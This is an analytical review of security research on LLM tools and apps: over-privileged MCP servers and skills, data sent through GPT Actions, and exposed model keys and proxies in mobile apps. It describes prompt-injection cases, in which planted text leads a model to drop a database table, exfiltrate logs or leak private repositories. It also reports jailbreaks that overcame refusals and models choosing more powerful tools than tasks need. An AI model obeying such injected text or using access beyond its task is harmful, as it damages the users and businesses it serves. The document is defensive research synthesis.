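Many tools have more access than they need, judging by their setup instructions. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect models to databases. For 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions called for a more powerful database account than the code needed. Ordinary cloud software has the same fault, but when a language model decides how to use a tool, a stranger may be able to exploit the extra access just by writing text that the model reads.

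### Access granted minus access needed

Over-privilege is the access a tool has but doesn't need. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) write this as G \ R, meaning everything in G that is not in R, where G is the set of permissions the developer granted and R is the set the code requires.

Suppose the garden shop adds a reporting tool that tells the owner how many spades it sold last week. The shop's database has five tables: orders, products, customers, staff and suppliers. The tool only needs to read the orders table, but the developer connected it with the administrator's password, which lets it read, change or delete every table. That gives it 3 × 5 = 15 permissions. It needs one, so the excess is 14. With an account that could only read the orders table, the tool would produce the same reports and the excess would be zero.

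The number of unneeded permissions an app's tools have is a poor guide to the danger. In an online shop's app, permission to read the product descriptions is harmless because they are already on the website, but permission to delete the customer table could ruin the shop. Some studies therefore sort permissions into classes such as reading, writing and administration.

The answer also depends on whether "needs" means what a tool needs to function or what it needs for the current task. A refund tool needs permission to issue refunds, but not while the chatbot is answering a question about opening hours. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the second, stricter standard. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the task would still succeed without it. Comparing a tool's permissions with its code is easier because it doesn't require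 knowing what users will ask.

### How extra access becomes dangerous

In a conventional reporting program, a programmer writes the database queries in advance. If those queries only read data, the program won't delete anything, even with an administrator account, unless an attacker finds a flaw that lets them run their own commands. Some database tools for models instead accept whatever query the model writes in SQL, the standard database language. Prompt injection can change what the model writes, and then the account's permissions may be the only limit on the damage.

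Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was meant only to read data for reports but had an administrator's credential. An ordinary reporting query worked as intended. But when the researchers put hostile text into the material the model was working from, the server sent the SQL command DROP TABLE, which deleted an entire table of user identifiers, names and email addresses. The database logged this as a permitted operation by an authenticated account, because it checks what the account may do and has no record of what the server is for. The command would have failed if the account had been read-only.

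Extra permission to read can be dangerous too. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a support assistant that reads customers' tickets. An attacker submits a ticket saying the fix requires collecting the logs from the company's data warehouses, compressing them and uploading them to a certain web address. The assistant may have permission for each step. The paper's authors work for companies that sell security and compliance products or MCP software. They use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

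A shop's chatbot can't avoid untrusted content, because customers write to it. The developer therefore has to limit which private data it can read and how it can send data out. Permission to read the whole customer table, or an email tool that nobody uses, may give an attacker the last capability needed to steal data.

This kind of theft has also been reported with coding assistants. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a case in which an instruction planted in a public code repository led an assistant to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They also cite evidence that models use excess access even without an attacker. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than the task required over 30% of the time.

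### What MCP servers use and what they ask for

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured which powerful functions MCP servers use, but not whether they need them. The study used a program to search the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from an online marketplace for functions that could do harm if misused. It found network functions in 1,438 applications (56%), system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%).

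The paper calls these "threats", but a weather tool has to use the network to fetch a forecast, and a coding tool may have to start other programs. If anything, finding a function in the code suggests that the tool needs it. The counts show how many servers could do serious damage if an attacker took control of them, but not how many have access they don't need.

Li and colleagues do identify weak isolation as a cause of over-privilege, though. Phones make each app ask before it uses the camera or the user's files, while MCP servers typically run directly on the user's computer with little or no isolation. A server that only needs the network can therefore usually read the user's files too. By that standard, many of the applications with no file functions in their code were also over-privileged when people ran them without isolation.

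The database study comes much closer to measuring excess access. Ma and colleagues searched 10,862 server records from two public collections and found 272 servers that used SQL databases. They could retrieve the code of 254; the rest were private or no longer available. For each one, they compared the database privileges in the setup material with the operations in the code, classifying both as read-only, write or administration. They counted a server as over-provisioned if its setup material called for a higher class than its code used.

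Of the 207 over-provisioned servers, 47 explicitly requested the highest level of access, such as a superuser account, but 31 of those 47 had code that only read and inserted data. One server's recommended configuration used a superuser account to read three tables of information about the database itself.

The 81.5% figure could overstate or understate real over-privilege. It could be too high because a careful owner might ignore the instructions and create a narrower account. The researchers also could not assess queries that the server receives only at runtime, so a tool that lets the model write any SQL may need more access than its code suggests. The figure could be too low because the three access classes are broad and miss a lot of excess access. For example, a server that can read every table but needs only one would pass, because both count as read-only. The result also applies only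 to database servers, which made up about 2.5% of the original records.

Published code may not work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from one large category in the official registry, those that run on the user's own computer and come from the npm software library. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 started properly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed for other reasons. Studies of repositories therefore probably include many servers that nobody uses, and the over-privilege rate among those in use could differ.

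Researchers have also begun to study agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an AI agent how to do a task. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 of them in July and August 2026. They found evidence that half could run system commands and 13% could access credentials. These figures, like those for MCP applications, describe what the skills can do, not how much access they need.

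Wu, Wang and colleagues tested whether each skill needed a suspicious action by generating user requests for the skill, removing the action, and checking whether the skill still completed the task. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) did something that the request didn't authorise or require. One skill was supposed to record periods of focused work and draw a graph of them. When asked for the last week's graph, it also instructed the agent to collect network settings and the user's command history, and to send information to someone on Telegram.

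The 9.6% is much lower than the 81.5% partly because it counts what skills did during a task, while the database figure counts access that the tools might never use.

### What GPT Actions collect

Actions, which connect custom GPTs to outside services, may also receive more data than they need. When a GPT calls an Action, the model fills in parameters, such as a city or an email address, from what the user has written. The GPT's builder chooses these parameters and so decides which information leaves OpenAI's systems.

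In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues combined listings they collected in April 2024 with an existing dataset, for a total of 343,122 GPTs. Of these, 8,192 had at least one Action, and the researchers could reliably extract the parameters of 5,286. A classifier sorted these GPTs' 44,102 parameters by the kind of information each could carry, and put 15,392 (35%) into sensitive or identifying categories.

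That total mixes very different kinds of information. About a third is web addresses and language settings, which are often harmless. Passwords account for 779 parameters, email addresses for 654 and medical history for 98. The largest category, with 5,083 parameters, is conversation text, which could contain anything the user has typed.

An app may need the sensitive data it collects. A GPT that writes CVs, for example, needs the user's email address and employment history. Identifying excessive access therefore requires comparing the data a tool receives with the tool's purpose. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Healthy Chef, a recipe assistant with two Actions. The Action that looked up recipes received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but the one that served advertisements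 received the user's whole message, including health information that the recipe search didn't need.

The study covers 4,592 Actions from about 119,000 GPTs, collected in May 2024. It counts 145 types of data across all the Actions combined. About half of the Actions collected five or more items, and a fifth collected ten or more. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that collected security credentials such as passwords or API keys, which OpenAI's rules prohibited.

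Carrillo and colleagues tested what data GPTs send by connecting three Actions to their own servers. A weather Action received only the location the user had typed, with no hidden location data from the device. An Action with a parameter for the original text received the user's entire message, including sensitive details such as names, even though its description included an instruction to mask them. The researchers had copied this Action from a builder who apparently relied on that instruction to protect users' privacy. In the third test, a CV builder, the model tried to fill every parameter it could from the user's message, so an unnecessary parameter is likely to collect the matching data whenever a user mentions it.

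Privacy policies did little to warn users. According to Carrillo and colleagues, only 792 of the GPTs (15%) had a policy that fully disclosed the data they could send, and 753 of those had no parameters for personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 could send personal data and had a policy naming all of it. The paper's counts suggest that roughly 3,900 GPTs had at least one parameter for personal data, so only about 1% of them would have fully disclosed what they could send.

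The standard was strict and required a policy to name every type of data. A general statement that the service "may collect your personal information" counted as partial disclosure, as did a parent company's general policy. Another 43% of the GPTs had partial disclosure. For 38%, the policy was missing, could not be opened, or mentioned none of the relevant data. Some builders had linked to Google's website or a Canadian government page.

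Wu, Jaff and colleagues found that 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all their data collection, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The 5.8% isn't directly comparable with the 15%, because they counted Actions instead of GPTs and used a different method to match policies to data. Both studies relied on language models or other automated tools to read the policies, so some of their judgments will be wrong.

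### How ordinary cloud software compares

Serverless applications are a useful comparison because their developers also have to decide what each piece of code may access. A cloud company runs these applications on demand, so the developer doesn't manage a server. Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's service, containing 1,293 functions. They worked out which permissions the code required and compared these with those in the configuration file. By this measure, 376 applications (47.7%) had more permissions than their code required.

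One task-management application had five functions, which created, listed, fetched, updated and deleted tasks. All five had the same six permissions, although each needed only one, so 83.3% of the permissions granted were unnecessary. An attacker who took over the function for listing tasks could therefore also delete them.

The most extreme cases came from wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions at once. For example, an asterisk after the name of Amazon's storage service grants every operation the service offers. Applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions, compared with 15 for those without. A few such applications can greatly raise the overall average, which the paper gives as 419 permissions in its introduction and 683 in its results. The totals in the results support the higher figure. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

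| | Database MCP servers | Serverless applications |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 254 public repositories | 789 open-source applications |
| Access granted | What the setup material calls for | What the configuration file grants |
| Access needed | Operations visible in the code | Permissions inferred from the code |
| Unit of comparison | Three broad classes | Individual permissions |
| Over-privileged | 81.5% | 47.7% |

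Because of these differences in method, the results don't establish that AI tools are nearly twice as likely to be over-privileged. Instructions in a public repository have to work for many people, so whoever writes them has a reason to recommend an account that will never cause an error. A configuration file is closer to what somebody actually ran. The broader classes should have the opposite effect on the comparison, by making excess access harder to detect in the database servers.

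Other ordinary software can have as much unnecessary access, or more. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, had more permissions than they needed. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives examples from applications that connect to Google accounts. A Slack add-on for creating and sharing files requests permission to see, edit, create and delete everything in the user's Google Drive. Canvas, a platform for schools, requests full access to Drive but only reads files, so that students can pick one to submit.

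Most of the excess access therefore seems to come from an old habit of granting broad permissions because it is easier. The main difference with AI products is that attackers can exploit that access more easily. To misuse the Slack add-on's permission to delete files, an attacker would normally have to break into the add-on or steal its credentials. If an AI assistant has the same permission and reads outside documents, the attacker might only need to plant a sentence in one of them.

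Permission systems for AI tools are also less developed than those for Android apps and browser extensions. Older studies found that developers of those apps and extensions asked for more permissions than they needed, but the platforms at least stopped the software from using permissions it hadn't requested. Agent skills have a similar-looking field where the author lists tools, but according to Pandey and colleagues, listing a tool only removes its confirmation prompts, and the skill can still use unlisted tools. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared anything, and 59% of those declared less than they could do.

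### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to give each tool a credential that allows only the access it needs. The garden shop's reporting tool would use a database account that can only read the orders table, so a manipulated model couldn't use the tool to read the customer table or delete anything. Setting up one such account takes a little work, but the work increases with the number of tools. Ma and colleagues point out that a separate account for each server requires someone to coordinate identities and rules across the server, its installation and the database, and that developers often reuse an existing account instead.

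Narrow credentials are harder to choose for an assistant that does many different tasks. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common kind of access token, it can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the theft of private code described above. But the user might next ask it to fix a failing program, which requires write permission, and then to work in another repository.

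Sometimes a developer can't get a narrow enough credential. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The limits can only be as precise as the options the service offers, and *OAuthHub* concludes that Google's are too coarse for some purposes, so that apps have to fetch more data than they need and filter it themselves. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live remote servers. Only 30% used OAuth, and 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, which give the same access for every task until someone changes them.

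A read-only mode is simpler, and software outside the tool can enforce it even when the password allows more. Ma and colleagues built a program that checks each database command an MCP server sends and blocks any that exceed the server's assigned class. It stopped the DROP TABLE attack, and 123 working MCP servers still worked normally with it. The check added 28 millionths of a second to the average query and reduced the number of queries the system could handle by 13.6%, and few shops would notice either change. But they assume that the server runs on the same machine as the database. A read-only mode also can't stop theft, because copying every customer's address only requires reading the data.

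Developers can also limit the model to a list of allowed tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting the arguments of each call, such as the recipient or the amount, and how much data it returns. For example, a shop might let its chatbot email only the address on the customer's account. Each restriction can block legitimate actions, so the paper argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

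To write such a list, a developer has to know what each tool does. MCP has optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on the servers he could start had no labels at all. According to *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), 9.93% of tools have a description that doesn't match their code, and about a quarter of these mismatches involve effects that the description leaves out. A developer who allows a tool because its description mentions only reading may also be allowing it to write.

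Software can limit some excess access automatically. Wu, Wang and colleagues automatically rewrote skills so that an excessive action would run only when the user's task called for it. This cut such actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test. But automatic trimming can also remove access that an app needs. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried reduced permissions on a few of their serverless applications, one function stopped working because their analysis had missed a permission it needed.

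When a tool needs to take actions that could cause serious harm, the developer can require a person to confirm them. Holding the garden shop's large refunds for approval, for example, takes an employee's time and makes the customer wait. Confirmation also becomes less effective the more often people have to give it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists "consent fatigue", the tendency to approve requests without reading them, among the threats to MCP systems. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but someone who approves almost everything may well miss the rare request they should refuse. Confirmation is therefore best kept for the few actions that could do serious harm, with the amount and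 recipient clearly shown. Some providers build such prompts into their own products.

A developer can also instruct the model to limit its use of powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests a system prompt that tells the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before using a stronger one. It also proposes training models to do this. These measures could reduce accidental misuse, but they don't remove the access, so an attacker could still get the model to use it.

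Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise between broad access and constant prompts. An agent would start with very little access and could get more for a limited time by drawing on a budget that refills gradually. Stronger permissions would use more of the budget, for example 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. These amounts would increase as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination such as the lethal trifecta. The multiplier is s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent would have after the request. It is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. With all three, the formula divides by zero, and the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

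The agent couldn't get around this by giving up one permission before asking for the next. If it had read private data, that would count until the session ended and the system discarded the conversation, because the data could still be in the model's context. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each permission carries and which combinations to forbid.

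## Do apps protect their model keys and servers?

Many apps do not protect their model keys and servers. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested 444 iPhone apps with AI features and could use the model behind 282 of them (64%) without going through the app, at the developer's expense. In 146 of these, the app exposed the provider's key or the developer's server accepted requests from anyone. The other 136 required a token, and it is less clear how serious those cases are.

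### How an app reaches the model

Suppose the garden shop also has a phone app with a chatbot. The app allows ten free questions a day and limits each one to 500 characters, and its system prompt restricts the chatbot to gardening. The quickest way to build it is to put the shop's API key inside the app, which then contacts the provider directly. But anyone who extracts the key can send the provider whatever they like, and the shop will pay for it. None of these restrictions will apply, because the requests no longer come from the app.

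Encryption protects an app's traffic from strangers on the network, but the phone's owner can install a certificate that lets other software decrypt the traffic and expose the key. The Wake Forest University team behind the iPhone study recorded traffic this way on their own test phones. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* and Google's Gemini documentation both tell developers to keep keys out of released apps and send requests through their own servers.

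Such a server is a back-end proxy, which holds the key and passes requests on to the provider. But if the proxy answers anyone who knows its address, a stranger can copy the address from the app's traffic, use the model without seeing the key, and bypass any limit that only the app enforces. In one case Gao and colleagues describe, the app sent the proxy the model choice, system prompt and maximum answer length along with the user's message. If a proxy forwards these settings unchanged, a stranger can replace all of them.

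The proxy can keep strangers out by requiring a token, a temporary pass that the server issues to the app, usually when the user logs in. Many apps use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which can contain the user's identity and an expiry time, and carry a signature that reveals tampering. The server has to check the signature and expiry time on every request, and keep its own count of each user's requests. Apps without a login are harder to protect, because the server must determine whether a request comes from the real app. *Insecure API usage*, part of Google's Android Developers guidance, lists this among the most critical challenges.

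### Who was in the iPhone study

The researchers searched Apple's US App Store in October 2025 for terms such as "GPT" and "AI assistant" and found 5,619 different apps. They drew a random sample of 1,092, which six computer science students tried on their phones. The students kept 444 apps and excluded 108 that would not download, install or start, 318 that required payment, special registration or the user's own API key, and 222 in which they found no working AI feature.

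A tester then sent each app a prepared question while software recorded the traffic. The researchers repeated the request from a computer, replacing the question with a different, harmless message, and counted the app as exposed if the model answered.

Of the 282 exposed apps, 54 sent the provider's key in readable form, including 42 keys for OpenAI and seven for Gemini. Another 92 had a proxy that required no credential. The remaining 136 had a server that accepted a token copied from the app's traffic.

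Of the 54 apps with readable keys, 28 (52%) also sent their system prompt in the same request, so an attacker could read the prompt without getting the model to reveal it. The paper's introduction gives this share as 47%, apparently because it divides the 28 by all 60 exposed apps that contacted a provider directly, including six that used tokens.

The token cases are weaker evidence of a mistake. People who record their own phone's traffic will find their own token, and the server is supposed to accept it until it expires. The important safeguard is a limit on how much one user can do with the token. The researchers sent only one test request per credential to minimise the impact on developers, so they did not measure such limits, and some of the 136 apps may have had good ones. An open proxy could also limit requests from a single internet address, but it has no reliable way to tell its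 users apart.

### How the headline changes with the denominator

The exposure rate can be anything from 5% to 64%, depending on which apps and which failures one counts.

| Type of exposure | Apps | Share of the 444 tested | Share of the 1,092 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 282 | 64% | 26% |
| Readable key or open proxy | 146 | 33% | 13% |
| Readable key only | 54 | 12% | 5% |

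The paper uses both 64% and 26% as headline figures, and Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* repeats them without explaining the difference. The 64% covers apps whose AI features the students could use without paying, and paid apps may be better or worse. The 26% is calculated as if all 648 excluded apps were safe, although nobody tested their security and many had no AI feature to expose. The 33% is probably the most useful figure for judging developers' practice, because it excludes the doubtful token cases and the untested apps.

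*Your Key is Mine*, an earlier poster by three of the same researchers (Gao, Wang and Zhang), reports a rate of 25.6%, or 52 of 203 apps with confirmed AI features. Because this rate includes only those apps and covers only embedded keys and open access, the comparable figure in the larger study is 33%, not the 26%.

The change of denominator also explains an odd result in the larger study. Health and fitness apps reportedly had the highest exposure rate, at 47%, but the highest category rate can't be lower than the overall rate, given as 64%. The category rates must be based on the 1,092 apps, not the 444. The paper counts 355 productivity apps, which would leave only 89 of the 444 for all other categories, yet those categories had 140 exposed apps. The overall rate among the 1,092 apps is 26%, so 47% is above average, but it represents only seven of 15 apps. Finance and medical apps had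 no exposures, and the researchers suggest stricter regulation as a possible reason. With only five and ten apps in these categories, the result could easily be chance.

The study probably also missed some exposed apps. Of the 444 apps, 143 resisted interception in some way, and the researchers got past the defences of only 58. The most common defence, ignoring the phone's proxy settings, failed in 48 of the 59 apps that relied on it alone, while combined defences failed in only 3 of 43. Blocking interception doesn't remove a key from the app, so some of the 85 apps that resisted may have the same fault.

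### What developers fixed in three months

The researchers reported the problems to the makers of all 282 apps and repeated the original requests 90 days later. According to the paper's abstract, 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and 72% "remained exploitable". The paper's detailed results contradict the 72% figure.

| Result after 90 days | Readable keys and open proxies | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
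| Request still worked | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Server refused access | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Server unreachable | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Other server error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 146 | 136 | 282 |

Only 66 apps (23%) still answered. The 72% includes every app that did not clearly refuse access, even the 83 whose servers had become unreachable. Some of the developers of those 83 apps may have shut the service down, while others may have moved it to a new address that is just as open.

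The 28% is also doubtful, because 51 of the 78 apps counted as fixed had only rejected an expired token. A working server does that anyway, and these servers might still have accepted a fresh one. The other 27 apps were clearly fixed, as 15 developers cancelled their keys and 12 added an access check to an open proxy. Those 27 are about 10% of all the exposed apps, or 18% of those with readable keys or open proxies.

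Open proxies accounted for 31 of the 36 apps in the more serious group that still worked. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of fixing an open proxy. A developer can replace an exposed key but has to build an access check for an open proxy, because it has no credential to cancel.

The retest also revealed mistakes in the 30 apps whose old tokens still worked. Thirteen used tokens with no expiry mechanism, five issued JWTs without an expiry date, and five accepted expired JWTs. One server accepted a one-hour token more than four months after it expired. Six more apps set token lifetimes of at least 100 days, including an app with over 100,000 user ratings whose token was valid until 2125.

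If a developer removes a key from an app but leaves it active, anyone with the old version can still use the key. David Schmidt and colleagues found that developers often make this mistake, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*. They analysed 10,331 Android and iOS apps, found 416 working credentials of all kinds, and compared apps from 2023 with their 2024 updates. In their data, iOS apps were more likely than Android apps to expose secrets.

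### Android apps have similar problems

Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Scout*, examined 181 Android apps by hand and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). This measure is broader than the iPhone study's because it includes apps whose only failure was, for example, a length limit that the user could exceed. Eleven of the 181 apps (6%) exposed credentials for a provider they contacted directly, while 12% of the tested iPhone apps sent readable keys. The samples differ too much to say which system is safer, partly because the Android researchers deliberately included very popular apps.

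Most of the Android failures came from relying on the phone to enforce a limit. Of 68 apps that limited the length of questions, 63 checked the length only in the text box. The researchers got around payment limits in 95 of 115 apps. Some apps counted free questions on the phone itself, while others gave every new guest a fresh allowance, so a program could keep signing up as a new guest. The servers for two apps were still answering questions after the apps had disappeared from Google's store.

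The researchers then built a tool to find such flaws automatically and ran it on 2,950 apps. It produced working attacks on 120 (4%), a much lower rate than the manual study suggests. In most of the others, the tool never reached the app's chat feature. When the researchers opened that feature for it in 40 of these apps, it succeeded with another 18, so the 4% reflects the tool's limits more than how many apps are vulnerable.

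Reports of secrets in AI apps can also be misleading, because many of the secrets are unrelated to models. Cybernews researchers found at least one secret in the code of 72% of the 38,630 Android AI apps they checked, according to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*. But SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets* reports that over 81% of the secrets were for Google's cloud infrastructure, including databases.

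Google had long told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in public code. Leon showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that these keys could also start working for Gemini once someone enabled it in the same project. He found 2,863 such keys in an archive of web pages from November 2025. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* describes a similar search of the 10,000 most-installed Android apps, which found 32 keys in 22 apps, according to SecurityWeek.

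These developers had followed Google's instructions, so their exposed keys don't show carelessness. Google has since begun rejecting such keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites one developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a Gemini key was stolen.

### Exposed access and harmful content

A stranger who uses an exposed key bypasses the developer's safeguards, such as a ban on certain topics or an age check, but not the provider's. The most direct harm is to the developer. *Developers beware* (Roberts, 2026), Wake Forest's own announcement of the research, presents exposed keys as a financial risk to developers. Harmful requests could also get the developer's account suspended.

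The iPhone researchers did not test for content filters or try to read users' conversations, so their results don't measure how many apps produce harmful answers or expose private chats. An app can protect its key without filtering content, and vice versa.

In the Android study, Ibrahim and colleagues found a separate moderation model in only 8 of the 181 apps. In four of these, the app itself sent messages to the moderation model and used the result to determine whether to send them to the chatbot, so an attacker could skip moderation by contacting the chatbot directly. More than eight apps may have had a moderation model, since one on the developer's server might not show up in the phone's traffic.

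The model refused at least one of two dangerous questions in 120 apps, and the researchers used jailbreaks to overcome the refusals in 98 of those apps. That result mostly reflects the models of the time, because the apps usually relied on the provider's built-in moderation.

### Open-source applications and the servers that run them

Someone who installs an open-source application also has to protect it, and the software may not help much. In *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues studied 89 popular GitHub projects whose main function depends on a language model. Twenty had no access control. This is reasonable for a program one person runs on a laptop, and 52 of the 89 projects supported only a single user. But two of the 20 without access control supported several users.

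Fewer than a quarter of the projects had access controls such as a password login or user roles. The most common form of authentication was to have users supply their own API key, which means they pay for their own usage but doesn't by itself keep their data separate. One project, ChuanhuChatGPT, supports several users but stores their chat histories on the machine where it runs, so on a shared server one user may be able to read another's conversations.

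Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found no new class of coding error in the 295 GitHub security advisories they collected for *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. The advisories dated from January 2025 to January 2026 and mentioned language-model components. The most common flaws let an attacker's input run as code or commands, or involved loading untrusted data unsafely.

The researchers labelled 100 of the advisories by hand. At least six involved missing authentication, 18 involved prompt injection, and 20 involved giving a model too much power to act. Ten combined prompt injection with excessive power. In one of these, an attacker's prompt could change the input to a tool, which passed it to a function that ran commands. Advisories cover only the flaws that people find and report, so they can't show what share of applications is vulnerable. About four in five advisories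 had a fix when the researchers collected the data, but owners still have to install it.

Some owners of LiteLLM gateways leave the example administrator key in place. A gateway is a program that stores an organisation's keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet accepted the example key, which gave access to the provider keys.

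*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a broader scan by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required HTTP authentication. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, since software can check users in other ways.

Attackers are already searching for these servers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign in which attackers used an AI tool called ARTEX to look for model keys in LiteLLM and Dify, another AI application platform. Amazon detected the campaign with decoy servers that recorded the attackers' methods, but there is little information about how many real installations lost their keys.

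## Why do developers leave safeguards out?

The reasons depend on the safeguard. Developers without a content filter often know that a model can give harmful answers, but trust the provider to prevent them. Security checks are more often missing because developers don't know how attacks work or how to stop them. In both cases, many developers risk little by delaying the work. The evidence comes from small interview studies, which record the reasons developers give, and from product tests, which show what developers built but not why.

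### Independent developers in China

For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 people in China who build AI agents alone or in small teams. An agent here is an application whose model can take actions such as searching the web or sending an email. Thirteen built their products themselves or directly on an API, and eight used platforms that require little or no programming. The agents included tools for education, healthcare and finance.

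The researchers recruited 26 of the 28 participants through notices on the Chinese social media services Rednote and WeChat, and the other two through personal contacts. Eighty people responded, and the 28 who met the criteria all took part, for about $50 each. Only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy.

The risks the developers described were mostly bad output, such as false information in a lesson or an answer to a child who asks how to make a bomb. Ten developers had restricted their agents to fixed sequences of steps, mainly for reliability.

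They knew much less about attacks. Only one developer brought up prompt injection without being asked. Eight recognised that someone could use a crafted message to extract an agent's instructions or files, or make it misbehave. One of them had seen this happen with an animated character that answered viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode", told the character it was a cat and ordered it to meow 100 times, and it started meowing.

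Zhang and colleagues conclude that these developers are largely unaware of threats such as prompt injection. Their counts support a milder conclusion, since more than a quarter knew that such manipulation was possible. Eleven developers had not heard of some other threats, such as reverse engineering of models, even when the interviewer named them. But not knowing about reverse engineering may matter little for developers who use a provider's model, because protecting the model itself is mostly the provider's job.

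The developers took precautions but largely improvised them. In the design stage, 21 tried to reduce risks, typically by collecting less data or choosing a well-known service. Thirteen wrote their own protections, such as code to encrypt data or remove personal details, and few used specialised security tools. The study reports no formal risk assessment or automated security testing for any of the products.

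Developers often relied on personal trust instead of technical protection. One developer told users that the team could read their data and promised to avoid doing so whenever possible. The developer said users were generally satisfied with this.

Thirteen developers admitted sending users' data to outside services or storing it without encryption. The count combines the two practices, even though developers can avoid unencrypted storage but have to send users' messages to the provider if they build on a model it hosts.

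The sample is small, and people who volunteer for such interviews may be more engaged than most developers. The researchers did not inspect the products, so the precautions are self-reported. The interviews were open-ended, so a developer who didn't mention a reason may still have had it. Many of these products spread through chat groups instead of app stores, and the results may not apply to developers who work under other rules.

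### Creators and users of custom GPTs

Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024 for *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*. Nine had published custom GPTs for the public, eight had some experience building them or similar assistants, mostly for their own use, and six had only used them. The researchers recruited participants by advertising on forums and social media and by writing to 300 randomly chosen creators from OpenAI's store. The interviews were about privacy, so they provide little evidence about content filters, but they show how people on a shared platform divide up responsibility.

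Many participants had mistaken beliefs about where data goes. Seven thought the creator of a basic GPT, with no connection to outside services, could read users' conversations. OpenAI does not give creators this access. Four of the seven believed this even though they had built or helped build an assistant.

Other participants expected more protection than they had. One, who had built two GPTs, believed that an outside service connected to a research GPT would receive only an article's title and summary, even if he accidentally typed his name. What the service receives depends entirely on how the GPT's creator sets up the connection. In Carrillo and colleagues' tests, a service with a parameter for the original text received the user's whole message.

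Participants also disagreed about whose job it was to protect users. Three said it was the creator's, while six people who had built GPTs said it was OpenAI's. One of these six said he would feel responsible if his GPTs made money, but for now they were "just a freebie". OpenAI's terms made creators and users responsible for parts of the configuration and for requests to outside services. OpenAI did not check those services' privacy and security practices, so they could go unchecked if users relied on creators to do it and creators relied on OpenAI.

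Some creators also treated required safeguards as a formality. OpenAI required a privacy policy for GPTs that connect to outside services. One creator copied a standard policy from the company whose software he used to earn money from his GPTs. Another discovered the requirement while building his GPT and had ChatGPT write the policy. Copying or generating policies this way may explain some of the irrelevant ones researchers have found in the GPT Store.

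### The same habits in older software

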